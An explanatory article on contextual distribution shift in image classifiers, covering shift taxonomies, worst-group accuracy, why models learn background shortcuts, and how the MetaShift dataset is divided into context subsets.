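# Contextual distribution shift: how machine learning models are tested in contexts they were not trained on

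## What does it mean for the context to change between training and testing?

Contextual distribution shift is a difference between a machine learning model's training data and the data it later works on, in which the surroundings of an object change but the object itself does not. Suppose a program is trained to sort photographs into cats and dogs, and most of its training photographs show cats in kitchens and living rooms or dogs in parks and on beaches. The program may do well on new photographs of the same kind but fail on a dog lying on a sofa. The context includes the place, the other objects in the picture, the weather, and anything else that accompanies the animal without making it a cat or a dog. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) presents a large collection of photographs, sorted by context, to test for such failures.

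A change in context can greatly reduce accuracy. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) reports results for ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds mostly appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. Accuracy was 98% on ordinary images but 41% on images with the backgrounds swapped, which is below the 50% expected from guessing between the two classes. The paper also cites earlier reports of the same weakness in systems that diagnose skin cancer and collapsed lungs, where errors are more serious.

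### The assumption that training and test data match

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, here a photograph, and returns a label y, here "cat" or "dog". Statisticians treat the n training examples as a random sample from a probability distribution P(x, y), which fixes how often each combination of picture and label turns up. Ordinary training then looks for the function with the smallest average loss on that sample:

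(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss ℓ is larger when the prediction is worse. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). "Risk" is the statistical term for expected loss, and "empirical" means that the average is taken over the available examples. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes the goal of ERM as a low expected loss under the same distribution P that produced the training data. The formula does not refer to any other distribution.

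Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, write that supervised learning traditionally assumes that training data and deployment data share one distribution. Let P(x, y) be the distribution of the training data and Q(x, y) the distribution of the test data. If Q equals P, the test is in-distribution (ID). Otherwise, there is a distribution shift, and the test is out-of-distribution (OOD).

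The term "out-of-distribution" is broad and does not identify the mechanism that changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about agents that learn by trial and error, and the same is true for photographs. A workable definition of a shift also has to specify what stays the same, because if the data could change arbitrarily, the training examples would be useless for prediction.

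### Which part of the distribution changes

The joint distribution of pictures and labels splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

Here P(x) is the frequency of each kind of picture, P(y) is the frequency of each label, P(y | x) is the chance of a label given the picture, and P(x | y) describes what pictures with a given label look like. These quantities are used to define three standard kinds of shift.

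| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y \| x) | More of the photographs are night scenes, but each picture keeps its correct label |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x \| y) | Dogs go from half of the photographs to nine tenths, but the dog pictures look as before |
| Concept shift | P(y \| x) | P(x) | The same picture now has a different correct label |

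*NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of concept shift, in which a circle belongs to class A in training and class B in testing. No amount of training data in which circles belong to class A can teach a model that they belong to class B. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls concept shift perhaps the hardest of the three kinds of shift to adapt to, because P(y | x) is what a supervised model estimates.

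The change in the cat-and-dog case can be classed as a covariate shift or a concept shift, depending on which features of the photograph count as the input. Suppose the training data consists of 45% cats indoors, 45% dogs outdoors, 5% cats outdoors and 5% dogs indoors, while each combination makes up 25% of the test data. Half of the animals are cats in both sets, so P(y) stays the same. In a clear photograph, the animal determines the label regardless of the background, so P(y | x) also stays the same and the change is a covariate shift. But for a classifier that relies only on the background, the probability that an indoor scene shows a cat falls from 90% in training to 50% in testing, which is a concept shift.

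Covariate shift and label shift also occur together in practice. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche (2026) notes the criticism that covariate shift and label shift are each too narrow for common tasks. He studies a broader class of shifts, in which the ratio of test to training probability is a function of x times a function of y. Every shift in this class is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift.

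Chen and Xia raise a more basic difficulty. If no training photograph could show a dog under water, the training distribution doesn't determine the probability of "dog" given such a photograph, so there is no answer to whether P(y | x) has changed there. Chen and Xia avoid this problem by comparing test inputs with nearby training inputs, which makes their definition depend on distance.

### What makes a shift contextual

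Covariate, label and concept shift are defined in terms of probabilities, without reference to objects or backgrounds. Calling a shift contextual also makes a claim about what is in the picture. Liang and Zou define contextual shifts as those in which "the core object remains the same while the context changes". Their contexts are mostly other objects (such as a sink or a bench), places and weather. They also sort some photographs by properties of the object itself, such as its colour, which is a loose use of "context", since a dog's black coat is part of the dog. Zhang and colleagues separate object from context by giving every image a category label (cat, dog) and a domain label (on grass, in water).

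A stricter approach is to change the context directly. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) treats an image as a pair, the objects and their context, and replaces the context. In one version, it keeps the objects from a photograph and puts a new natural scene behind them. This makes context an independent variable, which it never fully is in ordinary photographs, since a dog outdoors is also in different light and is more likely to be running than asleep. The joins in composite images may themselves affect a model's output, so Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on unaltered photographs.

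Contextual shift differs from a shift in which new subclasses appear at test time. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) ask whether a model whose only training examples of dogs were Poodles and Terriers will recognise a Dalmatian as a dog. Here the object itself has changed, so a classifier that ignored every background could still get it wrong. Liang and Zou give the example of a "tableware" class with beer glasses in training and plates in testing.

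A change of context also differs from artificial corruption, such as blur or noise, which degrades the whole image, including the object, but leaves the scene as it was. Weather can fall into either category. Fog added to a finished photograph by a filter is a corruption, while real fog in the scene is part of the context. Success on one kind of shift is weak evidence of success on another. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cites models that withstand image corruptions but fail on images from a different dataset. Changes of style, from photographs to sketches or cartoons, are a further kind of shift. Zlotnikov and colleagues object that tests of this type change the object, composition and background together, so a drop in accuracy cannot be attributed to context.

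### New contexts or new proportions

To describe a contextual shift exactly, researchers divide the data into groups. A group contains all examples that share a label and a context, so two labels and two contexts give four groups. If P₁ to P₄ are the distributions within cats indoors, dogs outdoors, cats outdoors and dogs indoors, then the training and test distributions are weighted sums:

P = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + α₃P₃ + α₄P₄

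Q = β₁P₁ + β₂P₂ + β₃P₃ + β₄P₄

The weights in each line add up to one. In the example above, the α are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and each β is 0.25. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) defines subpopulation shift as a change in the weights of the groups between training and testing, while the groups themselves stay the same. This is a strong condition, because P₁ to P₄ must be the same in both lines. For example, cats outdoors in the test data must look like cats outdoors in the training data. That will hold only roughly for a context as broad as "outdoors", which covers both snow and beaches.

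In domain generalisation, the test contexts are absent from the training data, so their training weight is zero. Koh and colleagues call these contexts "domains", which may be hospitals, cameras or countries, and require that the training and test domains do not overlap. One of their tasks is to find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that contributed no training data. For the cats and dogs, an equivalent would be to train on photographs from houses and gardens and test on photographs from boats. Koh and colleagues typically aim for a low average error across new domains, but under subpopulation shift they aim for a low error on the worst domain. They also allow hybrids of domain generalisation and subpopulation shift. For example, test satellite images can come from later years than the training images, which makes them a new domain, and show the same regions in different proportions.

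Authors do not agree on whether unseen groups count as subpopulation shift. Koh and colleagues, Liang and Zou, and Kim and colleagues reserve the term for groups that occur in training. Santurkar and colleagues apply it to subpopulations that are entirely missing, such as the Dalmatians. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, take the broad view and list four types:

- spurious correlation, where a context goes with a label in the training data but not in the test data;
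- attribute imbalance, where some contexts are rare in training;
- class imbalance, where some labels are rare in training;
- attribute generalisation, where some contexts have no training examples at all.

*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) adopts the same list. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) use the term compositional shift for a case between the two positions. Their training data contain three of the four Waterbirds groups, which cover both kinds of bird and both backgrounds. The fourth group, water birds on land, appears only in the test.

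If a group is rare in training, one can count its examples more heavily, but this doesn't work if the group is absent, because there are no examples to count. Tasche therefore assumes that anything with probability zero in training also has probability zero in the test, which Tasche concedes is a rather strong assumption.

### Accuracy on the worst group

An overall accuracy figure depends on the mix of groups in the test set as well as on the model. Take a cat-and-dog classifier and 1,000 test images in the same proportions as the training data:

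| Group | Images | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats indoors | 450 | 98% | 441 |
| Dogs outdoors | 450 | 98% | 441 |
| Cats outdoors | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Dogs indoors | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 93.7% | 937 |

The model's average accuracy is 93.7%. Its accuracy on the group where it does worst, called the worst-group accuracy, is 50%, no better than a coin toss. If the four groups were equally common, the model's average accuracy would be (98 + 98 + 60 + 50) / 4 = 76.5%.

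Kim and colleagues prove an upper limit on this kind of drop. Average error can change by at most the gap between the highest and lowest group error, multiplied by half the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. Here the gap is 48 percentage points and each of the four weights changes by 0.2, so the limit is 48 × 0.4 = 19.2 points. The actual drop of 17.2 points is close to this limit because all the added weight goes to the two groups with high error.

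Worst-group accuracy is useful because it does not depend on the proportions of the groups. A weighted average cannot be lower than its lowest component, so this model's expected accuracy is at least 50% for any mix of these four groups. Sagawa and colleagues use the same fact for training, because the highest expected loss over all possible mixtures equals the loss on the worst group. The 50% minimum is no longer guaranteed if a new group appears or the pictures within a group change.

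Gaps of this size occur in practice. Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM had an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The smallest group, water birds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training images. Kim and colleagues found a similar gap with TabPFN-3, a recent pretrained model for tables of data. In their simulation, two large groups made up 90% of the training data and two small groups made up the rest. On a test set with equal groups, the model's mean accuracy was about 66% and its worst-group accuracy was about 31%.

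Worst-group accuracy can be unreliable because it is often calculated from few examples. With 50 test images of dogs indoors, an observed accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a five-point difference between two models could easily be due to chance. Using groups of equal size in the test set reduces this problem. Liang and Zou used a balanced test set of 576 images for their own dataset of cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors. When cats outdoors and dogs indoors made up 1% of the training images, a model trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) had an average accuracy of 75.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.2%.

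## Why do models fail when the context changes?

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used wildlife photographs to measure how a new location affects a classifier. The images came from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement. Each camera's background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot. The dataset has 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animals such as coyotes and bobcats.

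Ten of the cameras supplied the training images, all taken on even days. Images from the same ten cameras on odd days tested the classifier at familiar locations, and nine other cameras tested it at new ones. All the cameras stood in one region, so the same species appeared throughout. The classifier was Inception-v3, an image network that had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its error rates were:

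| Input | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping more than halved the errors, but the classifier still made over twice as many at new locations as at familiar ones. Cropping removes most of the background but keeps the lighting, the camera angle and some of the vegetation around the animal. More images from the same cameras made little difference. Accuracy at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the cropped training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

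The overall mix of species was similar at familiar and new locations, so label shift probably does not explain the gap. But each camera had its own mix of species, so the background would help a model identify animals at a familiar location but could mislead it elsewhere. Moving to another region can be even harder because it also introduces new species. To handle this, *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposed finding the animal with a general detector, then classifying it with a model trained on a few local images. *WildIng* (2026) combines the 2018 photographs with images from the African savanna to test models across regions.

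In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds, to separate the effect of the background from that of the light and the viewing angle. They used nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. In one version the new background came from another image of the same class, and in the other from an image of a random class. Both versions have the rough edges of a cut-out, so the difference in a model's accuracy between them measures the effect of the background.

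A ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes scored 89.9% with backgrounds from the same class and 75.6% with random ones. All the networks trained this way lost 13 to 22 percentage points, while networks trained on all of ImageNet lost 6 to 14. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer classes nor more training images explained the smaller drop. They also trained networks on backgrounds alone, with the object removed. These networks reached about 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

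Both experiments used older models, but newer ones show the same dependence. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 models and found that accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points between the most and least related backgrounds.

### How the context enters a prediction

Yang and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to separate the influence of the context from that of the object. They treat an image x as a combination of core features x_core, such as the shape of the animal, and an attribute a, which here is the context. The probability of a label y is then a product of three terms:

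P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

The core term compares how common an image's core features are among images with label y and among all images. The context term makes the same comparison for the image's context, but only among images with those core features. The class term is the frequency of label y.

In the earlier example, cats and dogs are equally common in the training data, and 90% of the cats and 10% of the dogs are indoors, so half of all images are indoor scenes. Suppose that cats look the same indoors and outdoors, and that dogs do too. If the shape in a blurred indoor photograph fits a cat and a dog equally well, the context term is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for cat and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for dog. A clearer shape would change the denominator equally for both labels, so the context favours cat by 9 to 1 in every indoor photograph. Since the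 class terms are equal, the classifier labels an indoor animal a dog only if the core evidence favours dog by more than 9 to 1.

If the shape in a photograph favours dog by 4 to 1 and the context favours cat by 9 to 1, the probability of dog is 4 / (4 + 9), or 31%, and the classifier outputs "cat". In a test set where half of the cats and half of the dogs are indoors, the context carries no information, so the correct probability of dog for the same photograph is 80%.

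The figure of 31% is the correct probability under the training distribution, so it is not a training mistake. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this for subpopulation shifts that leave the frequency of each label unchanged. It proves that a model can have the lowest possible expected loss on the training distribution, be nearly perfect there, and still fail after such a shift. More data from the same source would not help in that case.

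### The four types of shift in terms of the formula

The formula also defines more exactly the four types of subpopulation shift that Yang and colleagues list. In the examples below, the test data contain the relevant labels and contexts in equal proportions, except in the last type, where the new context only has to appear in the test data.

| Type | Example of training data | Effect on the formula |
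|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 90% of cats and 10% of dogs are indoors | The context term favours cat in every indoor image |
| Attribute imbalance | 95% of the images of each animal show daylight | Few night images from which to learn |
| Class imbalance | 90% of the images show dogs | The class term favours dog in every image |
| Attribute generalisation | No image shows an animal on a boat | The context term is 0 / 0 for boats |

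The formula explains attribute imbalance least well. Yang and colleagues write that this imbalance lowers a model's confidence in images with the rare attribute. But if night images are equally rare for cats and dogs, the context term is 1 for both labels, and the formula predicts no bias. The harm must then come from learning, since the model sees few examples of dogs at night. Under attribute generalisation, a model can succeed only by using the core features.

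Real datasets often combine several types of shift. Yang and colleagues find spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance in Waterbirds. They find only spurious correlation in their version of the MetaShift cats-and-dogs dataset, where the smallest group contains 196 of the 2,276 training images.

The explanation so far describes an ideal classifier that uses the exact probabilities of the training data. In a sharp photograph, the shape of a dog favours "dog" by far more than 9 to 1, so an ideal classifier would hardly ever call it a cat because of a sofa. Real networks do make such errors on clearly visible objects, so the rest of the explanation must lie in how training produces a classifier.

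### A model with two features

A very small example is enough to show how training can produce the failure. Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The core feature x₁ is always equal to y. The context feature x₂ is +2 indoors and −2 outdoors, and its larger size stands for a background that is easier to detect than the animal. A linear model computes the score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and outputs "cat" if s is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The loss on each image is exp(−ys), which is small when the score has the correct sign and is far from zero. Half of the images show cats, and a share p of all images belongs to the minority groups, cats outdoors and dogs indoors. This task is easy, because any model with a positive w₁ and with w₂ = 0 labels every image correctly.

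Training starts with both weights at zero and changes them in small steps that reduce the average loss. At the start, each image pushes the weights in the direction (yx₁, yx₂). The first number is 1 for every image. The second is +2 for the majority groups and −2 for the minority groups. The average push is therefore

(1, 2(1 − p) − 2p) = (1, 2(1 − 2p))

and the weights after the first step are proportional to it. For an image in a minority group, the product of label and score is then proportional to

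1 − 2 × 2(1 − 2p) = 8p − 3

This score is negative, and the label wrong, unless p exceeds 3/8 (37.5%). With p = 10%, the weights are proportional to (1, 1.6). A cat's score is then proportional to 1 + 3.2 = 4.2 indoors and 1 − 3.2 = −2.2 outdoors, so the model classifies the outdoor cat as a dog.

The error depends on how strong the context feature is as well as how rare the exceptions are. If x₂ took the values +1 and −1, the result for a minority image would be 1 − (1 − 2p) = 2p, and the model would classify it correctly from the first step.

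Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a condition of the same form for very wide neural networks, using a standard approximation that makes their training easier to analyse. Early in training, such networks on average misclassify the minority groups if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

Here α is the share of the majority groups, β_s is the strength of the spurious feature and β_c is the strength of the core feature. Setting α = 1 − p, β_s = 2² and β_c = 1² gives the threshold of 37.5% again. Fazla and Hashemi do not say how to measure the two strengths in a photograph, so we cannot use the condition to predict which real datasets will cause trouble. They did observe the expected order of learning in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. For land birds on land, the network's output for the background alone settled much sooner than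 its output for the bird alone.

### Why longer training may not remove the error

In the two-feature model, the error is temporary. Once the majority images have high scores, their loss is close to zero and they hardly affect the weights, so the minority images gain influence. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, analysed models of this kind. Their result implies that, with very small steps, the context weight here can never exceed

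¼ ln((1 − p) / p)

because at that value the pushes from the majority and minority groups cancel out. For p = 10% the limit is 0.55, so the context can shift a score by at most 1.1. The core weight has no such limit and grows roughly with the logarithm of the training time. When it passes 1.1, at the latest, the model labels every image correctly.

The model can take much longer to get the minority groups right when exceptions are rare. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two-feature model needs about 30 steps when p is 10% and about 400 when p is 1%. Nagarajan and colleagues call this cause of failure statistical skew. They show that the contribution of the context, relative to that of the core feature, shrinks only in proportion to 1 / ln t, where t is the training time. At that rate, going from a thousand steps to a million would halve it. A model trained for a practical number of steps therefore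 still relies somewhat on the context.

To test whether statistical skew also affects neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset in which every image appeared twice, once with a spurious feature that matched its label and once with one that did not. They then duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others by 10 to 1. The duplicates added no new information, and any boundary that had separated the classes still separated them. Even so, networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature at test time. The effect appeared with both handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

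Unlimited training would remove statistical skew but not what Nagarajan and colleagues call geometric skew. When a linear model can separate the classes, long training brings it closer and closer to the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that still give every training image a score of at least 1 in the correct direction. In the two-feature model, the max-margin classifier ignores the context because all cats have the same core feature and one small weight on it is enough for all of them.

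Nagarajan and colleagues found that the more images a classifier has to separate by core features, the larger its weights must be. They suspect this is because a larger sample contains more difficult cases, such as cats that look rather like dogs, but they do not prove it. A minority group has few images, so separating it by core features takes smaller weights than separating the whole dataset that way. The solution with the smallest weights therefore uses the context for the many typical images, plus just enough of the core features to get the few exceptions right.

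Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate the minority groups by core features alone, divided by the size needed for the whole dataset. For a context feature of +1 or −1, and leaving out small corrections, the context weight w of the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. When w is 0.6, moving a cat with a score of 1 from indoors to outdoors changes the context's contribution from +0.6 to −0.6. This lowers the score to −0.2, so the model classifies the cat as a dog. If r is close to 1, the upper limit on w is close to zero and the model hardly uses the context. Geometric skew also explains how a classifier can be right on every training image, including the exceptions, and still fail on new exceptions. The classifier learned only enough about the core features to fit the few exceptions in the training set.

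The proofs about the two skews cover linear models in which the core feature is as simple to use as the context. In photographs, the core feature is usually harder to use, since recognising a shape means combining many parts of the image, while green grass is easy to detect. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies this difference in a two-layer network. In its task, the label depends on whether two of the inputs are equal, so neither is informative alone. A third input represents the context and matches the label in most examples.

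The network learns the third input first, and the high scores it then gives to typical examples slow its learning of the true rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group. This happens with about as many examples as the network would need to learn the rule if the third input were uninformative. The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, they report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule but also keeps the shortcut.

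The training procedure may also affect whether a model relies on shortcuts. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) models training as a game between examples that pull the network towards different features. In this model, computing each step from the whole dataset favours shortcuts, while computing it from a small random batch favours core features. LaBonte and Muthukumar also use random batches but reach the opposite result. Their proof requires large batches, which make each step less random, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

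Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that such failures have no single cause, even in the simplest tasks. A remedy for one cause may therefore leave another in place. For example, training for longer reduces statistical skew but not geometric skew.

### When it is reasonable to use the context

A model that relies on context can be more accurate than one that ignores it. In the earlier example of blurred photographs, the shape favours one animal by 4 to 1, so a classifier that uses only the shape is right 80% of the time. If 90% of the animals are in their usual place, the best classifier goes by the place whenever place and shape disagree, and is right 90% of the time. Its accuracy equals the share of animals in their usual place, so it beats the shape-only classifier as long as that share is above 80%. Its accuracy falls to 50% when cats and dogs are equally likely to be indoors.

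The classifier that uses only the shape scores 80% in all of these cases. Yi and colleagues prove more generally that if a model's output does not depend on the context once the label is given, its expected loss stays the same however the association between label and context changes. In the example, the shape-only classifier is ten points less accurate than one that uses the context, as long as the old association holds. With sharp photographs this gap would almost disappear, because the shape alone would identify the animal.

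Experiments with real images show a similar loss of accuracy. Xiao and colleagues estimate that their standard classifiers need the background to get about 35% of the test images right. When they trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on such images rose by 17.3 percentage points, but it did worse than the standard network on unaltered photographs. When Bersch and colleagues placed objects on plain backgrounds, accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. People use backgrounds too, and Xiao and colleagues note that the background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted.

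Which classifier is better therefore depends on where it will be used, and can't be determined from the training data alone. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some users may want the highest overall accuracy, whatever correlations it relies on, and that methods for subpopulation shift could then do more harm than good. A hospital that reads scans from its own machines might be one such user, provided that its machines and patients stay the same.

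The background can become a less reliable clue even when a camera trap never moves. In their 2018 study, Beery and colleagues alternated training and test days because splitting the data at a single date made the test harder, even at familiar cameras. The vegetation and the mix of animals had changed with the seasons.

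## How is one dataset divided into many subsets by context?

To measure the effect of context, researchers need photographs of the same kind of object in many known contexts. They can set up cameras in different places or paste objects onto new backgrounds, but both methods take work and usually cover few kinds of object. Liang and Zou instead built MetaShift from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people had already listed the objects in each photograph.

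Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MetaShift* reports that over 33,000 people worked on Visual Genome through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Liang and Zou used a cleaned version of Visual Genome with 113,018 images and 1,702 kinds of object.

The card also includes the full record of one image, a cat on a dock. The record lists 13 objects, including a trailer, a building, a tyre, the ground and the cat's own head and tail. Some objects have attributes, such as "small" for the cat and "blue" for a wall. The fields for location and weather are empty. Liang and Zou used entries like these as tags to form their subsets.

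### From tags to overlapping subsets

Liang and Zou process one class at a time. For the class "cat", they take every image that contains a cat and form one subset for each additional tag. The subset cat(sink) holds all cat images that also have the tag "sink". An image can belong to many subsets, so the cat on the dock can appear in cat(dock), cat(trailer) and cat(ground). They then discard subsets with fewer than about 25 images. By default, the code for the Hugging Face copy also drops any class with fewer than five groups of images. Such rules help explain why only 410 of the 1,702 kinds of object became classes.

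An invented example shows the remaining steps. Suppose four cat subsets are left: faucet with 30 images, sink with 40, window with 50 and fence with 60. Faucet and sink share 24 images, sink and window share 8, and window and fence share 10. No other pair shares any images, so the four subsets contain 180 − 42 = 138 different images.

For each pair of subsets X and Y, Liang and Zou calculate the overlap coefficient:

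overlap(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|)

The numerator is the number of images in both subsets, and the denominator is the size of the smaller subset.

| Pair | Shared images | Size of smaller subset | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faucet and sink | 24 | 30 | 0.8 |
| Sink and window | 8 | 40 | 0.2 |
| Window and fence | 10 | 50 | 0.2 |

Each subset is a node in a graph for the class, called its meta-graph, and the weight of an edge is the overlap between the two subsets it joins. Liang and Zou drop edges with a weight below about 0.1, because a graph with fewer edges is easier to analyse. All three edges in the example stay, so the graph is a chain from faucet to sink to window to fence.

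The formula divides by the size of the smaller subset, so a narrow context entirely inside a broad one gets the highest possible overlap. If all 30 faucet images were among 2,000 images of cats indoors, the overlap would be 1, although 98.5% of the indoor images would have no faucet tag. A broad tag can therefore have strong edges to many narrow tags that are barely related to each other.

Two similar contexts can have an overlap of zero. MetaShift's *Preview*, a web page with examples and lists of tags, lists "clear", "cloudless" and "sunny" as kinds of weather, but the record of the cat on the dock has only one field for weather. If each image gets at most one of these words, dog(clear) and dog(sunny) share no images and have no edge between them, even though the scenes look alike. The graph can still show that they are related if both overlap with a third subset, such as dog(beach). Liang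 and Zou's measure of distance uses such indirect connections because it is computed from the whole graph.

### Merging similar subsets

Testing a model on cat(sink) after training it on cat(faucet) would hardly be a test of a new context. For their experiments, Liang and Zou therefore merge similar subsets with the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in a graph. A community is a set of nodes with more connections among themselves than one would expect by chance. The algorithm looks for a division with high modularity, which for weighted edges is

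Q = Σ [w_c / m − (k_c / 2m)²]

The sum runs over the communities. The total weight of all edges is m, the weight of the edges inside community c is w_c, and k_c adds up the edge weights at every node in c, so an edge inside the community counts twice. The second term is the share of the weight that would fall inside the community by chance.

In the example, m is 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2. The algorithm starts with every subset in its own community and moves one subset at a time wherever the move raises Q most. Faucet joins sink. Window has equally heavy edges to sink and fence, but it joins fence, because sink already has a heavy edge to faucet and one would expect it to have more connections by chance. For the communities {faucet, sink} and {window, fence}, the values of k_c are 1.8 and 0.6, so

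Q = (0.8 + 0.2) / 1.2 − (1.8 / 2.4)² − (0.6 / 2.4)² = 0.21

The algorithm then treats each community as a single node and tries to merge them. One community with all four subsets would have a Q of 0, so the algorithm stops with two communities.

Faucet and sink clearly belong together, but window and fence are a doubtful pair, since many cats at windows are indoors and most cats on fences are outdoors. The algorithm uses only the number of shared photographs, not the meanings of the words, and ten shared photographs were enough to join window and fence. Anyone who builds a test this way should check the merged groups first.

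### Choosing the training and test images

The user chooses which subsets to train on and which to test on, or uses the same subsets for both in different proportions to create a subpopulation shift. In Liang and Zou's main test of domain generalisation for cats and dogs, all the test images show dogs and are tagged "shelf". The training images of dogs come from pairs of other subsets, such as cabinet and bed or boat and surfboard.

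Suppose we train on the merged window and fence subsets and test on the merged faucet and sink subsets. The training side has 50 + 60 − 10 = 100 different images, and the test side has 30 + 40 − 24 = 46. Eight images show both a sink and a window, so they are on both sides. Liang and Zou remove such images from the training data, which leaves 92 training images. Otherwise, the model could memorise these eight images in training and get them right in the test.

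Removing shared images shrinks the training set more when the contexts are close. Training on faucet and testing on sink would mean deleting 24 of the 30 training images. Small shifts are therefore harder to set up than large ones, unless the subsets are big.

*MetaShift Animals*, a dataset of eight animal classes in *A²* (2026), shows how this deletion can distort a real dataset. *A²*, which studies a method that crops images to their main object, assigned half of each class's tags to training and half to testing. For example, elephants with people, rope or trees went to training, and elephants with water, umbrellas or dirt went to testing. Removing the shared images left 3,690 training images and 10,829 test images. Only 57 of the training images showed zebras, compared with 2,230 of the test images.

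Horses made up 32% of this training set but 5% of the test set, while zebras rose from 1.5% to 21%. The dataset combines a change of context with a large label shift, so a model could do badly on zebras because the contexts are new or because it saw few zebras in training. The totals also count some photographs several times. The test set has 6,043 different images, each appearing about 1.8 times on average, so a mistake on one image can count more than once.

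### The size of the collection

The full MetaShift collection has 12,868 subsets in 410 classes, an average of 31.4 subsets per class and 200.4 images per subset. The subset sizes add up to about 2.6 million, but there are at most 113,018 different images, so each image appears in an average of about 23 or more subsets. Results on different subsets are not independent because the subsets share images. In the invented example, 24 of the 30 faucet images also count towards the accuracy on sink.

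The contexts are of three kinds:

| Kind of context | Number of tags | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Other objects in the image | 1,702 | Sink, frisbee, surfboard |
| General settings | 37 | Indoors, rainy, kitchen, beach |
| Attributes of the object | 114 | Orange, wooden, sleeping, round |

Most of the tags name objects, and a few of these indicate the setting better than others. A surfboard usually means a beach, while a cap could be anywhere. The attributes describe the object itself, so training on dog(jumping) and testing on dog(sitting) changes the dog's pose and perhaps its visible shape.

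The size of MetaShift depends on the version. MetaShift's *Getting Started*, the guide to the released files, gives 17,938 candidate subsets. Of these, 13,543 have more than 25 valid images, which is 675 more than the paper's total. By default, MetaShift's scripts generate only eight classes. Liang and Zou later matched the collection to ImageNet so that researchers could test existing ImageNet classifiers on it without retraining. The matched version covers 867 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with an average of 19.3 subsets per class.

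Researchers also build their own tasks from MetaShift. *HSFM* (2026), which proposes a training method, uses 1,123 training images of cats on sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes. Its test set has 201 images of cats and 259 of dogs, all with shelves, whereas Liang and Zou tested on 129 images of dogs with shelves and none of cats. Yang and colleagues used a third version. Accuracies that two papers report "on MetaShift" may therefore come from different test sets.

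### The same procedure on COCO

The same steps can divide any dataset that has several tags per image. Liang and Zou repeated them on COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs in which annotators marked 80 kinds of objects. This produced 1,321 subsets and 80 meta-graphs, one per kind of object. The subsets had an average of 389 images but a median of 124, so a few very large subsets raise the average.

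COCO has labels for the objects in a photograph, but not for whether it was taken indoors. To build an indoor and outdoor task for cats and dogs, Liang and Zou inferred the setting from the other objects. They counted kitchen equipment, electronics, appliances and furniture as indoor, and vehicles and sports equipment as outdoor. This will often be right, but a cat on a car in a garage would count as outdoor, so the two contexts are more precisely defined by which objects accompany the animal.

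### Other ways to build a collection

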